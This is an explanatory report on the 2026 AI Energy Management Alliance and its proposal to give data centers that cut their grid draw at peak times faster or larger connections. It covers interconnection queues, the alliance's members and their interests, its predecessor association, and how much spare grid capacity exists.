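# The AI Energy Management Alliance: flexible data centers in exchange for faster grid connections

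## Why a data center can wait years for a grid connection

On 16 September 2026, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance (AEMA), a US coalition of AI and energy companies. The alliance proposes that a data center that can reliably cut its draw from the grid when electricity is scarce should get a faster or larger connection in return (Harder, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, 2026).

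A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that stores and moves their data. Roughly half of its electricity runs the computing equipment and about another 40 percent cools it, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Most developers want to buy that electricity from the local utility, but some utilities cannot supply it until they have new power plants or power lines, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center itself.

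### Power, energy and the worst hours of the year

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a customer uses energy at a given moment. One megawatt delivers one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy in an hour, so a data center drawing a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day. Figures for whole countries are given in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 MW, and terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh.

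National figures on data centers usually measure energy use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. That is an average of about 22 GW over the year. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh (11.8 percent), with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

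Even current data center electricity use is uncertain, because nobody collects complete statistics. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts US consumption at 256 TWh, as E&E News reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, while the Energy Institute's figure for 2025, which McCarthy charted for Canary Media, is nearly 313 TWh. Forecasts are even less certain. Smith and colleagues base theirs on expected shipments of servers and chips, and they do not model what happens if the grid cannot connect them all. Their central case also treats every custom AI chip sold worldwide as if it were installed in the United States. Both choices tend to raise the forecast. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

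For a grid connection, a data center's power demand (in megawatts) matters more than its total energy use (in megawatt-hours). Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because operators build in redundancy and leave room for maintenance. At that rate, data centers using 649 TWh a year would need 148 GW of connections. In one of their alternative scenarios, the AI servers are busier and consumption rises by a fifth to 782 TWh, but the connection capacity stays at 148 GW because the machines are the same.

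The rest of the power system is similarly built for peak demand. Suppose a town draws 60 MW on average but 100 MW on the hottest afternoon in August. It needs 100 MW of power plants and wires, plus a reserve, and much of that stands idle for most of the year. Lawson and colleagues write that the US system has enough supply and transmission capacity for new customers in most hours. Planners design it for the relatively few hours when it is under strain, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Sivaram (2026), Emerald AI's chief executive, estimates in the launch article, *Data centers can be good citizens*, that this leaves room for 100 GW of moderately flexible data centers.

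The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, expected peak demand in summer 2026 to be 11 GW higher than a year earlier, largely because of data centers. It expected this increase even after grid operators in many parts of the country had lowered their projections.

### From application to energization

Power plants have joined the grid under standard federal rules since 2003, but large customers have mostly had no equivalent. In *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that utilities tended to handle requests individually, although some grid operators had begun to set up formal queues. There is also no agreed size at which a customer becomes a "large load". The US Department of Energy has used a threshold of 20 MW, while Texas law uses 75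 MW.

A developer first applies to the utility, stating the site's location, how much power it wants and when. Applying is cheap by industry standards. A 2025 Texas law requires study fees of at least $100,000, proof that the applicant controls the site, and disclosure of any similar request elsewhere in the state. A developer who does not know which utility will be quickest therefore has good reason to apply to several. Powell and colleagues cite analysts who think there may be as many as ten requests for every data center that gets built. By April 2026, the queue of large customers in Texas had reached about 410 GW, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* (2026).

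Next, engineers study how the new customer would affect the network. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. There, an intermediary such as the local utility usually submits the request to PJM, which then determines whether it needs a "system impact study" to find out if the transmission network has enough spare capability. The engineers look most closely at whether, at peak demand, a line would overload, the voltage would sag, or the region would run short of power.

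Planners commonly enter the data center into that calculation at 100 percent of its maximum draw, even if it uses half of its connection on average. Under an ordinary contract, the customer may take its full amount at any time, and the utility has to deliver it. Grid operators have historically assumed that customers will do so as they need to, as Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist note in *Large Load Reform*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Planners also cannot count on demand dipping in the afternoon. The federal Annual Energy Outlook for 2026, which CleanTechnica excerpted in *Data Center Server Energy Use Grows Across The Commercial Building Stock* (2026), assumes that servers draw essentially the same power at every hour of the day. Cooling systems tend to work hardest in hot weather, when the rest of the grid is also strained. If a planner entered a lower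 number and the data center exceeded it during those hours, other customers would be at risk of a blackout. To enter a lower number safely, the planner needs a limit that the data center cannot exceed when the grid is strained.

If the study finds a problem, the customer waits for upgrades such as a new line, a larger substation, or perhaps new power plants. Powell and colleagues say that a data center takes six to twelve months to design and build, while the transmission projects that serve it take five to ten years. Large transformers alone take most manufacturers two to four years to deliver. Speculative applications add to the delay, because when a project drops out after its study, engineers may have to redo their work for the projects behind it in the queue.

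Utilities and regulators also decide which upgrades the data center pays for and which go into everyone's rates. Buckeye, a power supplier in PJM's territory, told federal regulators that about 10 GW of growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's zone, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Some transmission owners now ask for guarantees. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes agreements under which the customer commits revenue, posts financial security and pays a fee if it withdraws. The security often reflects the expected cost of supplying the site for ten years.

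In the last step, energization, the utility switches on the supply once the equipment is in place. Large sites often take their power in stages as the operator installs more computers.

### Two different shortages

A connection can stall because the region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, or because the power lines into one area are full, even if the region has enough power plants.

PJM is the clearest case of a shortage of generating capacity. It forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. A later forecast lowered the 2030 peak by less than 1 GW. Quartz (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor calls data center growth the main reason for the tight supply and high prices there. New power plants are slow to relieve the shortage because they have their own queue. Quartz cites an analysis by the research organization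 RMI, which found that the average time from application to commercial operation in PJM rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025.

Local transmission is the tighter constraint where data centers cluster. Northern Virginia has the country's densest cluster, and companies that sell grid technology told federal regulators that it is creating intense pressure to build new lines. A Google energy executive said in January 2026 that transmission had become the company's biggest obstacle to powering data centers from the grid, according to Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* (2026).

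A flexible data center would have to respond differently to a shortage of power plants than to an overloaded line. When a region is short of power plants, reducing demand almost anywhere in it helps, and grid operators can often see the need coming in the weather forecast. Relieving an overloaded line requires a reduction in the right place, and the need may arise within minutes on a mild day because another line has failed. A developer who promises to use less power during heat waves may therefore solve the regional shortage but still have to wait for a connection because local lines could overload.

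### Firm and non-firm service

Firm service is power that grid planners intend to have available at all times. With non-firm service, the operator may cut the supply under conditions in the contract, and each cut is called a curtailment. Demand response is the broader practice of paying or requiring customers to use less power at particular times. Utilities were using it long before the AI boom.

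In September 2022, a heat wave brought California's grid close to its limit. Stem, a company that manages batteries at commercial and industrial sites, reported that its customers' batteries supplied about 86 MW and 268 MWh during a five-hour alert on 6 September. That is an average of about 54 MW, since 86 MW held for all five hours would have supplied 430 MWh. Anyone who relies on a customer's promise to draw less power from the grid needs to know how much less and for how long.

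Non-firm service can also be temporary. The data center connects early, accepts curtailment while the utility builds the upgrades, and moves to firm service when they are finished. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told PJM to create such a service for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

### Who decides

The local utility has a monopoly on delivering power in its territory. It connects the customer and builds most of the local equipment. A state commission approves its retail rates, including how it divides costs among households, shops and data centers. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission network and the wholesale power market across many utilities. The Southeast and large parts of the West have no such operator. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, so it approves the regional operators'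 rules. It does not regulate them in most of Texas, because the grid there does not exchange power with neighboring states in the ordinary way.

Large customers do not fall clearly on either side of this line. The law firm Pillsbury explains that for decades even steel mills and refineries counted as retail customers under state oversight. In October 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider standard federal procedures for connecting large customers, and state regulators objected. In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional operators it oversees to justify or revise their rules. According to White & Case, the order covered only transmission service, including how operators study requests for it, and FERC declined to assert new jurisdiction over the connections themselves. States still control the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power to a data center,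 and siting and construction, according to *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* by the law firm Van Ness Feldman.

FERC could require PJM to offer a service for data centers that agree to limit how much power they draw, but it could not decide how much of a new line's cost a household in Ohio pays. Anyone who wants faster connections for flexible customers therefore has to persuade federal and state regulators separately, and then the utility that builds the connections.

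### How long the wait is

Sivaram wrote at the launch that a new US data center can wait "a decade or more" for a connection. Google, a fellow founder of the alliance, has given the most direct public support for this claim. Marsden Hanna, its head of sustainability and climate policy, said in January 2026 that waits had passed ten years in some parts of the country. Techzine's *Connecting data centers to the power grid poses a major obstacle* reports that one utility told Google it would take 12 years just to study the timeline.

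Other accounts give shorter waits. Powell and colleagues report that upgrades and connection may take five to seven years or more. Majkut and colleagues describe waits of up to seven years in some regions. In Northern Virginia, Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average for a 100 MW connection, while the consultancy KPMG puts delays to large projects at up to four years. RMI's eight-year figure for PJM appears to describe power plants, so it is of little use for estimating data center waits.

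A decade is the high end of the range, and the evidence for it is mostly one large customer's account. Delays of four to seven years have broader support. Nobody can give a reliable national average, because utilities publish little about which projects are in their queues or how they are progressing. Still, waits have clearly grown. Powell and colleagues cite a veteran developer who recalled that only a few years ago the company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year.

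Sivaram attributes the wait to the need for enough capacity to meet demand in the highest-demand hours. This explains the wait for upgrades needed only at those times, which a data center might avoid if it reliably cuts its grid use then. It would still need a transformer and a line to its site, and it could still be stuck behind a few hundred gigawatts of applications from projects that may never be built.

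## Who founded the alliance and who joined it

Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI founded the alliance. Emerald AI sells software that adjusts a data center's power use to conditions on the grid. Eighteen others joined as launch partners. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists them all from the companies' announcement. The alliance's executive director is Frank Lacey, a consultant who has spent most of his career in competitive power supply and demand response.

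### The founders

All three founders would profit from faster connections for flexible data centers. Google builds and runs its own data centers and has complained publicly about the wait for power. It has also agreed with utilities to cut its demand by up to 1 GW when needed, so it could be among the first to qualify for any reward. Nvidia sells chips for data centers, and customers who cannot get power have less reason to buy them. Emerald AI probably has the most at stake relative to its size. Data center owners already have some reason to buy its software, but they would have a much stronger one if it got them connected years earlier.

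Nvidia also owns a stake in Emerald AI. Its venture capital arm, NVentures, took part in the $24.5 million seed round that Emerald AI (2025) announced in July 2025. NVentures invested again in March 2026, in a $25 million round that brought the start-up's total funding to $68 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia's support for Emerald AI's approach is therefore not independent. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has also invested in Emerald AI, as an individual.

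### The launch partners

The 18 partners range from an AI developer to a policy group, and most sell something a flexible data center would need.

| Type of organization | Launch partners | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Anthropic | Earlier access to computing power |
| Data center developer | Verrus | Sites that open sooner |
| Chipmaker | Analog Devices | Sales of components that measure and control power |
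| Power producers | AES, Constellation, NRG, RWE | Large new customers |
| Utility | National Grid | Revenue from customers it could not otherwise connect yet |
| Batteries, on-site energy and their financing | Calibrant Energy, Fluence, Generate Capital | Equipment sales and investments at data centers |
| Demand response | Voltus | More customers who are paid to cut their use |
| Grid software | Camus, Encoord, GridUnity, Splight | Utilities that need new tools to study and manage flexible connections |
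| Policy group | ClearPath | Support for its energy policies |
| Business not described in the launch coverage | PassKey | Unclear |

Harder calls AES a utility and Sivaram calls it a power producer. It is both, since it owns power plants as well as local utilities in Indiana and Ohio.

Accounts of the launch also differ on how many members the alliance has. Sivaram wrote that it was starting with 18 member companies, which matches the number of launch partners and seems to leave out the founders. Harder counted 20 companies and organizations, without listing them all. The announcement lists 21 founders and partners in total.

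Some members compete with each other. Suppose a data center has to draw 20 MW less from the grid for four hours. It could use Emerald AI's software to slow down its computing, or install batteries from a company like Fluence and keep computing as usual. If a rule rewarded only one of these methods, the other company would lose business. The alliance wants regulators to reward any technology that delivers the reduction, a position both companies can support.

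A utility that connects a flexible data center gains a large customer sooner, and that customer's payments help cover the cost of wires the utility has already built. But US regulators generally let utilities earn a return on what they invest, so a utility may lose some profit when flexibility makes a new line unnecessary. National Grid, which serves parts of New York and Massachusetts, had already shown interest in faster connections. Its partnership with the company GridCARE could shorten the wait for large customers in New York, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

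Voltus pays businesses to reduce their demand and sells the combined reduction to grid operators. It knows from experience how much money can depend on the details of the rules. PJM would not pay for some of these reductions without smart-meter data to prove they were real. Voltus and the advocacy group Mission:data argued to FERC that most of the major utilities in PJM's territory had not made the data readily available. McCarthy describes the result as a catch-22 that has deprived PJM of gigawatts of demand response. A similar requirement for flexible data centers could decide which companies can sell to them.

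### Who is not on the list

Google is the only one of the largest US cloud companies in the alliance. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are not members. Digital Realty is not a launch partner either, although it is working with Nvidia and Emerald AI on a flexible data center of nearly 100 MW in Virginia.

Several power companies that have worked with the founders are missing too. In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it and Emerald AI were working with six energy companies on data centers that connect faster and can support the grid. AES and Constellation later became launch partners, but Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra did not.

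Most big US utilities are outside the alliance, including Dominion, which serves Northern Virginia's data centers. No regional grid operator is a named member, although Parker (2026), Nvidia's head of sustainability, includes grid operators among the groups that the alliance "convenes" in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*. Parker may mean that they will take part in discussions. The members cannot secure faster grid connections on their own, because most of the utilities and all of the grid operators and regulators that would have to provide them are outside the alliance.

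### The association of 2014

The alliance has the same initials as an older trade association, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance, and Harder describes the launch as technically a relaunch. Three companies that sold demand response, EnerNOC, Comverge and Johnson Controls, founded the original group in February 2014, as pv magazine reported in *Demand response alliance launched* (2014). Walmart, a demand response customer, was also a founding member, according to Wood in *Wellinghoff to Advise New Demand Response Trade Association*. Jon Wellinghoff, a former chairman of FERC, became the group's strategic counsel, and Frank Lacey, then at Comverge, was its vice chairman.

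The demand response industry already had two trade associations, but they focused on education and expertise and did little policy work, according to Utility Dive. Meanwhile, the three founding companies were fighting a case together in Pennsylvania, where utilities and power producers had questioned the cost of demand response programs. Wellinghoff expected more opposition from traditional power suppliers, because demand response would cut into their profits.

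Four power producers now belong to the relaunched group. Their interests are different this time because a new data center is a new customer. When a factory already on the grid cuts its use on a hot afternoon, producers lose sales when prices are highest. A flexible data center also buys less that afternoon, but it buys power for most of the rest of the year, and without flexibility it might still be waiting for a connection.

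The old association spent much of its time on the rules that determine whether planners can count on demand response and how much they pay for it. In comments to California's energy commission, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance (2015) complained that the state called demand response a preferred resource but virtually ignored it in planning. The new alliance has a related complaint about how planners treat data centers.

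By 2023 the association was worried that demand response was shrinking in PJM. Grid operators such as PJM hold auctions in which they pay power plants to be available when supply is short, and pay customers to be ready to cut their use. The Advanced Energy Management Alliance's *Key Issues Facing Capacity Market Demand Response and PJM Reliability* (2023) showed that demand response bought in these auctions had fallen by 31 percent, from 11,126 MW for 2021/22 to 7,669 MW for 2024/25. The association blamed the auction price, which fell from $140 to about $29 per megawatt per day over the same period. That lowered the yearly earnings from a 1 MW reduction from about $51,000 to less than $11,000, before the demand response company took its share.

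The same presentation described data centers as frequent participants in demand response programs. But it put the average demand response resource at less than 1 MW, even when it counted a group of small customers as one resource. A data center that could cut its demand by 25 MW would provide a larger reduction than 25 average resources combined, but if it failed to do so, the shortfall would also be much larger.

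The association had already asked for a penalty when a customer falls short. PJM had changed its rules so that it could call on demand response without declaring the kind of emergency that triggers its usual penalties. In comments to PJM's board, the Advanced Energy Management Alliance (2023) proposed a penalty for these cases, set at perhaps 30 percent of the emergency rate. Its members would have had to pay it, but they considered having no fixed penalty worse, because a company that underperformed might then face an investigation by FERC's enforcement office and would not know in advance what the failure would cost.

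These comments date from August 2023. Sivaram told reporters that the association had become largely inactive by the time of the relaunch.

### Is the alliance the first of its kind?

Parker calls the alliance "first-of-its-kind". Sivaram made a narrower claim at a briefing before the launch, saying that it is the only one of the many trade associations for AI, data centers and energy that concentrates on flexible AI data centers. Heatmap News' *AI Heavyweights Team Up to Promote Demand Flexibility* (2026) reported the remark and described the group as the evolution of the 2014 association.

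Sivaram's version is plausible. The old association represented demand response for all kinds of customers, from supermarkets to steel mills. But an industry group that asks regulators to reward large customers for flexibility has existed for at least 12 years, and part of the new alliance carried over from it. Google, NRG, Voltus and Lacey's own firm, Electric Advisors Consulting, were all members of the old association in March 2023.

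The membership has changed more than the basic idea. The 2023 list also has 21 names, but only those three companies appear on both. Walmart is no longer a member, nor is ELCON, which represents large industrial electricity users. The original association said it would help represent consumers' interests, according to Electricity Forum's *Demand response providers launch new organization*. The new one has no member that mainly represents households, shops or factories, although it argues that they would benefit from its proposals. Representatives of these customers will have to test that argument in rate cases and FERC proceedings.

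### The director, the money and the record so far

When Lacey gave written evidence to Virginia's utility regulator in 2023, he had worked in the power industry for about 30 years (*Direct Testimony of Frank Lacey*, Lacey 2023). He began as a consultant, then worked for two competitive electricity suppliers, Strategic Energy and Direct Energy, and later for Comverge and its sister company CPower, which both provided demand response. He started his own consultancy in 2015. By 2023 he had also given expert testimony to utility commissions in nine other states and had twice been a witness at FERC technical conferences.

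This experience is useful for a group that has to persuade state commissions as well as FERC. Some of it came from working for a company that is now a member. In the Virginia case, Lacey testified for Direct Energy, by then a subsidiary of NRG, against part of Dominion's plan to recover past fuel costs. He argued that Dominion was trying to charge some customers for costs that arose after they had switched to other suppliers. Connecting large data centers raises similar disputes over who pays.

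Little is public about how the alliance pays for its work or makes decisions. The 2014 association was organized under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers nonprofit business groups that promote their members' common interests. The relaunched group may have kept that status. Its dues, budget and board do not appear in the launch coverage, so it is hard to tell whether a small software company has any real influence alongside Google and Nvidia.

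Harder reports that the alliance will take its case to federal and state regulators, regional grid operators and utilities, and Sivaram adds governors and federal policymakers. The old association was more cautious in public about seeking influence. When Utility Dive called it a lobbying group in 2014, its executive director, Katherine Hamilton, replied that it would not lobby but would do "communications, education and advocacy on regulatory issues".

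The alliance does not yet have much of a record. Parker's launch post invited other organizations to join, but no news outlet appears to have reported a new member by early December 2026. The press also does not seem to have covered any report or regulatory filing from the alliance since the launch. The alliance may have submitted unreported comments to FERC, particularly after the grid operators responded in November to the commission's June orders.

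## What the alliance offers and what it asks for

The alliance proposes that a data center get a grid connection sooner, or get a larger one, if it commits before connecting to cut its draw from the grid by a measurable amount when power plants or power lines are short of capacity. Sivaram addresses this proposal to governors, regulators and federal policymakers. According to Harder, Sivaram also said that a data center should qualify only if its ability to cut demand is "verifiable and enforceable".

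Suppose a developer wants 200 MW at a site where the network can supply only 150 MW on the worst afternoons of the year. Under the usual rules, the developer can settle for 150 MW or wait years for a new line. Under the alliance's proposal, the developer connects at 200 MW now and promises to draw no more than 150 MW on those afternoons. The grid planner models the site at 150 MW for those hours and finds no overload.

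The promise covers only what the site takes from the grid, so batteries or generators could supply the other 50 MW.

### The four principles

Parker summarized the alliance's principles at the launch:

1. Define a data center's obligations before it connects. These cover ride-through (staying connected during a brief disturbance on the grid), curtailment, and the response to a contingency, such as the sudden failure of a line or power plant.
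2. Standardize technical requirements, performance metrics and the sharing of operating data.
3. Create faster, "risk-adjusted" pathways for customers who make credible and verifiable commitments to be flexible.
4. Divide connection costs according to each customer's actual effects on the power system, including benefits such as avoided upgrades.

Both sides have reasons to settle the obligations early. A developer who learns after construction that the site must shed 50 MW within a minute may have no room left for batteries. A utility that waits loses leverage, because disconnecting a running data center is much harder than refusing a connection.

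Utilities and developers had begun to negotiate such deals before the alliance existed but still lacked common operating guidelines, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026). EPRI, the power industry's research institute, has developed a shared framework for data center flexibility (E&E News, *How Big Tech and Big Power are locking arms*). Common standards would let a software or battery company sell the same product to many utilities, which would benefit several of the alliance's members.

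Parker does not explain what "risk-adjusted" means. A utility could move flexible data centers ahead of others in the queue, which would delay the projects they overtook. Or it could study each site at the lower demand the developer has guaranteed, find that it needs fewer upgrades, and connect it sooner. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* favors the second approach, with planners using guaranteed operating profiles under which a new AI data center adds nothing to peak demand. That approach is easier to defend to other applicants, although the flexible site may still use spare capacity that one of them wanted.

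The cost principle will probably cause the most arguments. When flexibility makes a new line unnecessary, the utility has to estimate what that line would have cost. It also has to decide whether the data center only avoids paying for the new line or also earns a credit toward the existing lines it uses all year. Charging by actual impact could raise the bill for a data center in an awkward location, but the two examples Parker gives, avoided upgrades and better "ramping capability" (how quickly the system can adjust to changes in supply or demand), would both tend to lower it.

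Parker's summary has no figures for how much a data center must cut its power use, how many hours a year it must do so, or how much notice it would get. Regulators could accept all four principles and still disagree about most of what a developer needs to know before ordering equipment.

### Rewarding the result, whatever the equipment

The alliance calls its approach "technology-neutral" and "performance-based". Under this approach, a data center may use software, batteries, generators or any other method to reduce its grid draw, and the utility judges the reduction it receives without checking whether the site has installed a particular product. Parker proposes measuring how fast the data center responds, how long it can sustain the reduction, how predictable it is, and how it behaves in an emergency.

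Equipment differs in how quickly it responds and how long it can keep responding. A battery can respond almost instantly, but one that stores 80 MWh can supply 20 MW for only four hours. A generator takes longer to start but can run for as long as it has fuel. Software can slow down computing without extra power equipment, but for how long depends on how long the data center's users will wait for their results.

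Whoever sets the thresholds therefore decides which technologies can compete, even if none are named in the rule. Requiring a response within one second would exclude most generators, while requiring the cut to last 12 hours would make batteries very expensive. Regulators can justify the first requirement where the local problem is sudden line failures, and the second where it is long winter cold spells.

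### How a flexible connection differs from similar deals

Utilities already have several ways to get large customers to use less power or bring their own.

| Arrangement | What the customer agrees to | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible connection | Limit grid draw in defined conditions, as a term of connecting | A faster or larger connection |
| Demand response | Cut demand when called | Payment |
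| Interruptible tariff | Let the utility cut the supply | A lower electricity rate |
| Temporary non-firm connection | Accept curtailment until upgrades are finished | An early connection, then firm service |
| Obligation to bring generation | Build or buy new supply | Permission to connect, or a faster study |

Customers in ordinary demand response usually have their connections already, and the utility has built the network for their full demand. The 2014 association wanted policies that "compensate customers appropriately" for this kind of service, according to the mission quoted by Michigan EIBC. But such payments are a weak incentive for an AI data center, which values earlier access to power far more. At the PJM price for 2024/25, a site offering 25 MW would have earned less than $275,000 a year, which is trivial for a facility that costs billions of dollars. FERC commissioner Judy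 Chang has said that price signals are not enough to drive investment in demand response, according to E&E News.

An interruptible tariff is closer to what the alliance wants. A factory pays less for electricity, and the utility may interrupt its supply when the system is short of power. The contract could contain nearly the same terms as a flexible connection, but the tariff doesn't shorten the factory's wait for a connection if engineers still size the local lines for its full demand.

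Developers in regions without enough power increasingly have to choose between bringing new generation and reducing their demand when supply is short, according to *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* (Muthiah and Parmar, 2026). PJM proposed to curtail large customers who lacked matching new generation, which would have made flexibility mandatory for them. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed faster studies for large customers who bring generation. Critics say this plan favors utilities that own both power plants and wires over independent power producers, as *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation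 study plan* (Howland, 2026) reports.

A data center can also do both. Camus Energy (2025), with the modeling company Encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab, studied six hypothetical 500 MW data centers using transmission data from an unnamed utility in PJM. Part of each site's service would be firm, and the rest would be "conditional firm", which the grid operator could curtail. According to Latitude Media, the data center would have to secure enough generating capacity to cover the part that cannot be interrupted. This capacity could come from a power purchase contract, plants on the site, or a "virtual power plant", which combines many small batteries and flexible devices elsewhere.

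The study also suggests that flexibility can solve only a small part of the generation problem. In its model, each additional gigawatt of data center demand with only firm service required 2.17 GW of new generation and storage and added $764 million in supply costs, Utility Dive reports. Making 20 percent of the service conditional avoided 273 MW of the new capacity and $78 million of the cost, or about a tenth. Flexibility may still remove the need for a particular power line, but the study found that shortages of transmission and generation often hold up the same project, according to the American Public Power Association.

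### The argument in five premises

The alliance's case depends on five claims:

1. For most of the year, the grid has capacity to spare.
2. In the remaining hours, data centers can cut their grid draw by enough and for long enough.
3. Utilities and grid operators can verify these cuts and enforce the commitment to make them.
4. A data center that makes this commitment can connect sooner, or at a larger size, without making the grid less reliable.
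5. Other customers and the surrounding communities benefit too.

If all five are true, regulators have a good reason to offer flexible data centers a better connection.

Sivaram estimates the spare capacity at 100 GW, and every new data center uses some of it. Suppose a region has at least 3 GW to spare in all but 50 hours of the year. The first 3 GW of flexible data centers would have to cut back in those 50 hours at most. The next gigawatt would create shortages at other times, so the data centers would have to cut back for longer. How much new demand the grid can take therefore depends partly on how flexible its customers can be.

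Flexibility does not shorten every part of the wait, so a faster connection does not follow from the first three claims. The Camus study provides some direct support for faster connections. *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports that in some of the study's cases, on-site power for times of grid stress shortened the wait by as much as five years. But these results come from a model of one utility's network. Google backed the study, and Camus and Encoord later joined the alliance.

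The claim about other customers is separate, because a data center could keep every promise about the worst hours and still raise electricity prices during all other hours. State regulators, who have to protect households as well as attract industry, could then reasonably refuse it special treatment.

### Three difficult cases

A data center that keeps its computers running and switches to diesel generators whenever the grid is short of power would qualify under the alliance's approach, because it draws less from the grid. An article in Canary Media defines a flexible connection as one where customers supply their own power in the few hours when the grid cannot.

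Latitude Media is skeptical of this kind of flexibility and asks why a site with its own backup power would not use it all the time. Part of the answer is the number of hours involved, but accounts of it differ widely. Volts, a podcast that interviewed two people behind the Camus study, suggested that data centers might run on their own batteries and generators for 10 to 20 percent of the time, or roughly 880 to 1,750 hours a year. But Atkinson (2026), in *ESIG Plenary*, a slide deck by Camus's chief executive, promises grid power in more than 99 percent of hours, which leaves fewer than 88. Running diesel generators for 88 hours a year is plausible, although it would expose neighbors to exhaust, but running them for 1,750 hours would be much less so. The podcast may have confused the share of hours with the share of the connection that is conditional.

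Backup generators raise another problem. Google is one of seven companies that signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The signatories agreed, among other things, to make their backup generation available to the grid in emergencies, according to a summary by the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026). If Google received a faster connection for running the same generators in the same emergencies, regulators would be rewarding it for something it had already promised. They could avoid this by counting only reductions that go beyond the pledge.

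A data center that moves its work elsewhere is harder to judge. Suppose a company shifts 30 MW of computing from Virginia to Ohio during a heat wave. The shift helps if the problem is an overloaded line in Virginia, but not if the whole PJM region is short of power plants, because both sites draw on the same supply. The Virginia meter would show a 30 MW reduction in either case, so a rule that measures each site separately would reward the company even when the region got no relief. To prevent this, the grid operator could count the company's demand across the whole region or require the Ohio site to stay below a limit of its own. Parker's principles call for data sharing but do not mention where the work goes.

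The remaining case is a data center that is flexible for three years and then gets firm service. This is the temporary non-firm connection from the table, and Camus sells software for it. According to Atkinson's slides, utilities can connect data centers three to five years sooner by using flexible limits while they complete the upgrades. Such a site deserves a faster connection, but it has a weaker claim to a discount on upgrades because it has only postponed them. Parker writes that flexibility helps "avoid or defer" upgrades, but the difference between the two may matter a lot to other customers. The contract should end the limits when the upgrade is finished, not on a fixed date. Otherwise, a late transformer could leave the utility owing firm service that its network cannot deliver.

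### Campuses that generate their own power

Some developers who cannot get a timely grid connection are building campuses with their own power plants. Sivaram argues that this makes AI more expensive, because off-grid power is costly and complicated, and that it raises costs for everyone else, because private plants compete with utilities for turbines and transformers. Utilities also lose large customers whose payments could have funded upgrades and held down rates.

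EPRI's *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power* supports the first of these points, describing how the grid lowers costs and improves reliability by pooling many different resources. A campus without a grid connection has to provide its own reserve. If it needs 300 MW and uses 50 MW engines, it normally runs six, but to have two spares it has to buy eight, a third more. A grid can share its spare plants among millions of customers.

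Speed is the main reason to build such a campus anyway. Enchanted Rock's *Rethinking Power* says that modular generators let a data center secure firm power immediately, without waiting years for the utility, and avoid the risk of stranded assets (equipment that loses its use before it has paid for itself). Enchanted Rock sells on-site generation, so its claim of immediate power deserves some caution. Exponent is more reserved, saying that bringing power may not suit many of the largest projects but can help a developer get around long queues and complicated rules. A campus that pays for its own power plant also has a political advantage, because it is less exposed to the complaint that households are subsidizing it. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge calls for companies to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need, although they can do that and still connect to the grid.

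Sivaram's point about turbines is weaker than it looks, because a flexible data center on the grid still uses electricity nearly all year, and where power plants are scarce, someone has to build more. In the Camus study, flexibility avoided only about an eighth of the new generation and storage. The argument about lost customers is stronger, provided the rates a data center pays cover more than the cost of serving it.

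The founders do not object to on-site power. NVIDIA and its partners said in March 2026 that data centers could use their own generation and storage as "bridge power" to open sooner, and later use the same equipment to support the grid. Emerald AI also tells policymakers that flexibility will complement other solutions. For example, a campus could run on gas engines for two years, then connect to the grid and keep the engines for the 50 hours each year when the grid is most strained. Its owner would have paid for a power plant that is idle almost all the time, as utilities have long done to meet peak demand.

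## How much room the grid has for flexible demand

The alliance's first premise is that the grid has capacity to spare for most of the year. In the launch article, Sivaram wrote that the grid is "only 50% utilized on average" and that data centers could unlock 100 GW by being "just moderately flexible" in the grid's worst hours, but gave no source for either number.

### Where the 100 GW comes from

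The 100 GW figure almost certainly comes from a Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025). It estimated how much new demand the existing US power system could serve if the new customers cut their use when the grid is most strained. The estimates were 76, 98 and 126 GW, depending on how much energy those customers would give up over a year. Duke's Nicholas Institute, which published the study, later rounded the middle figure to "nearly 100 GW" in its *Key Takeaways* (2026).

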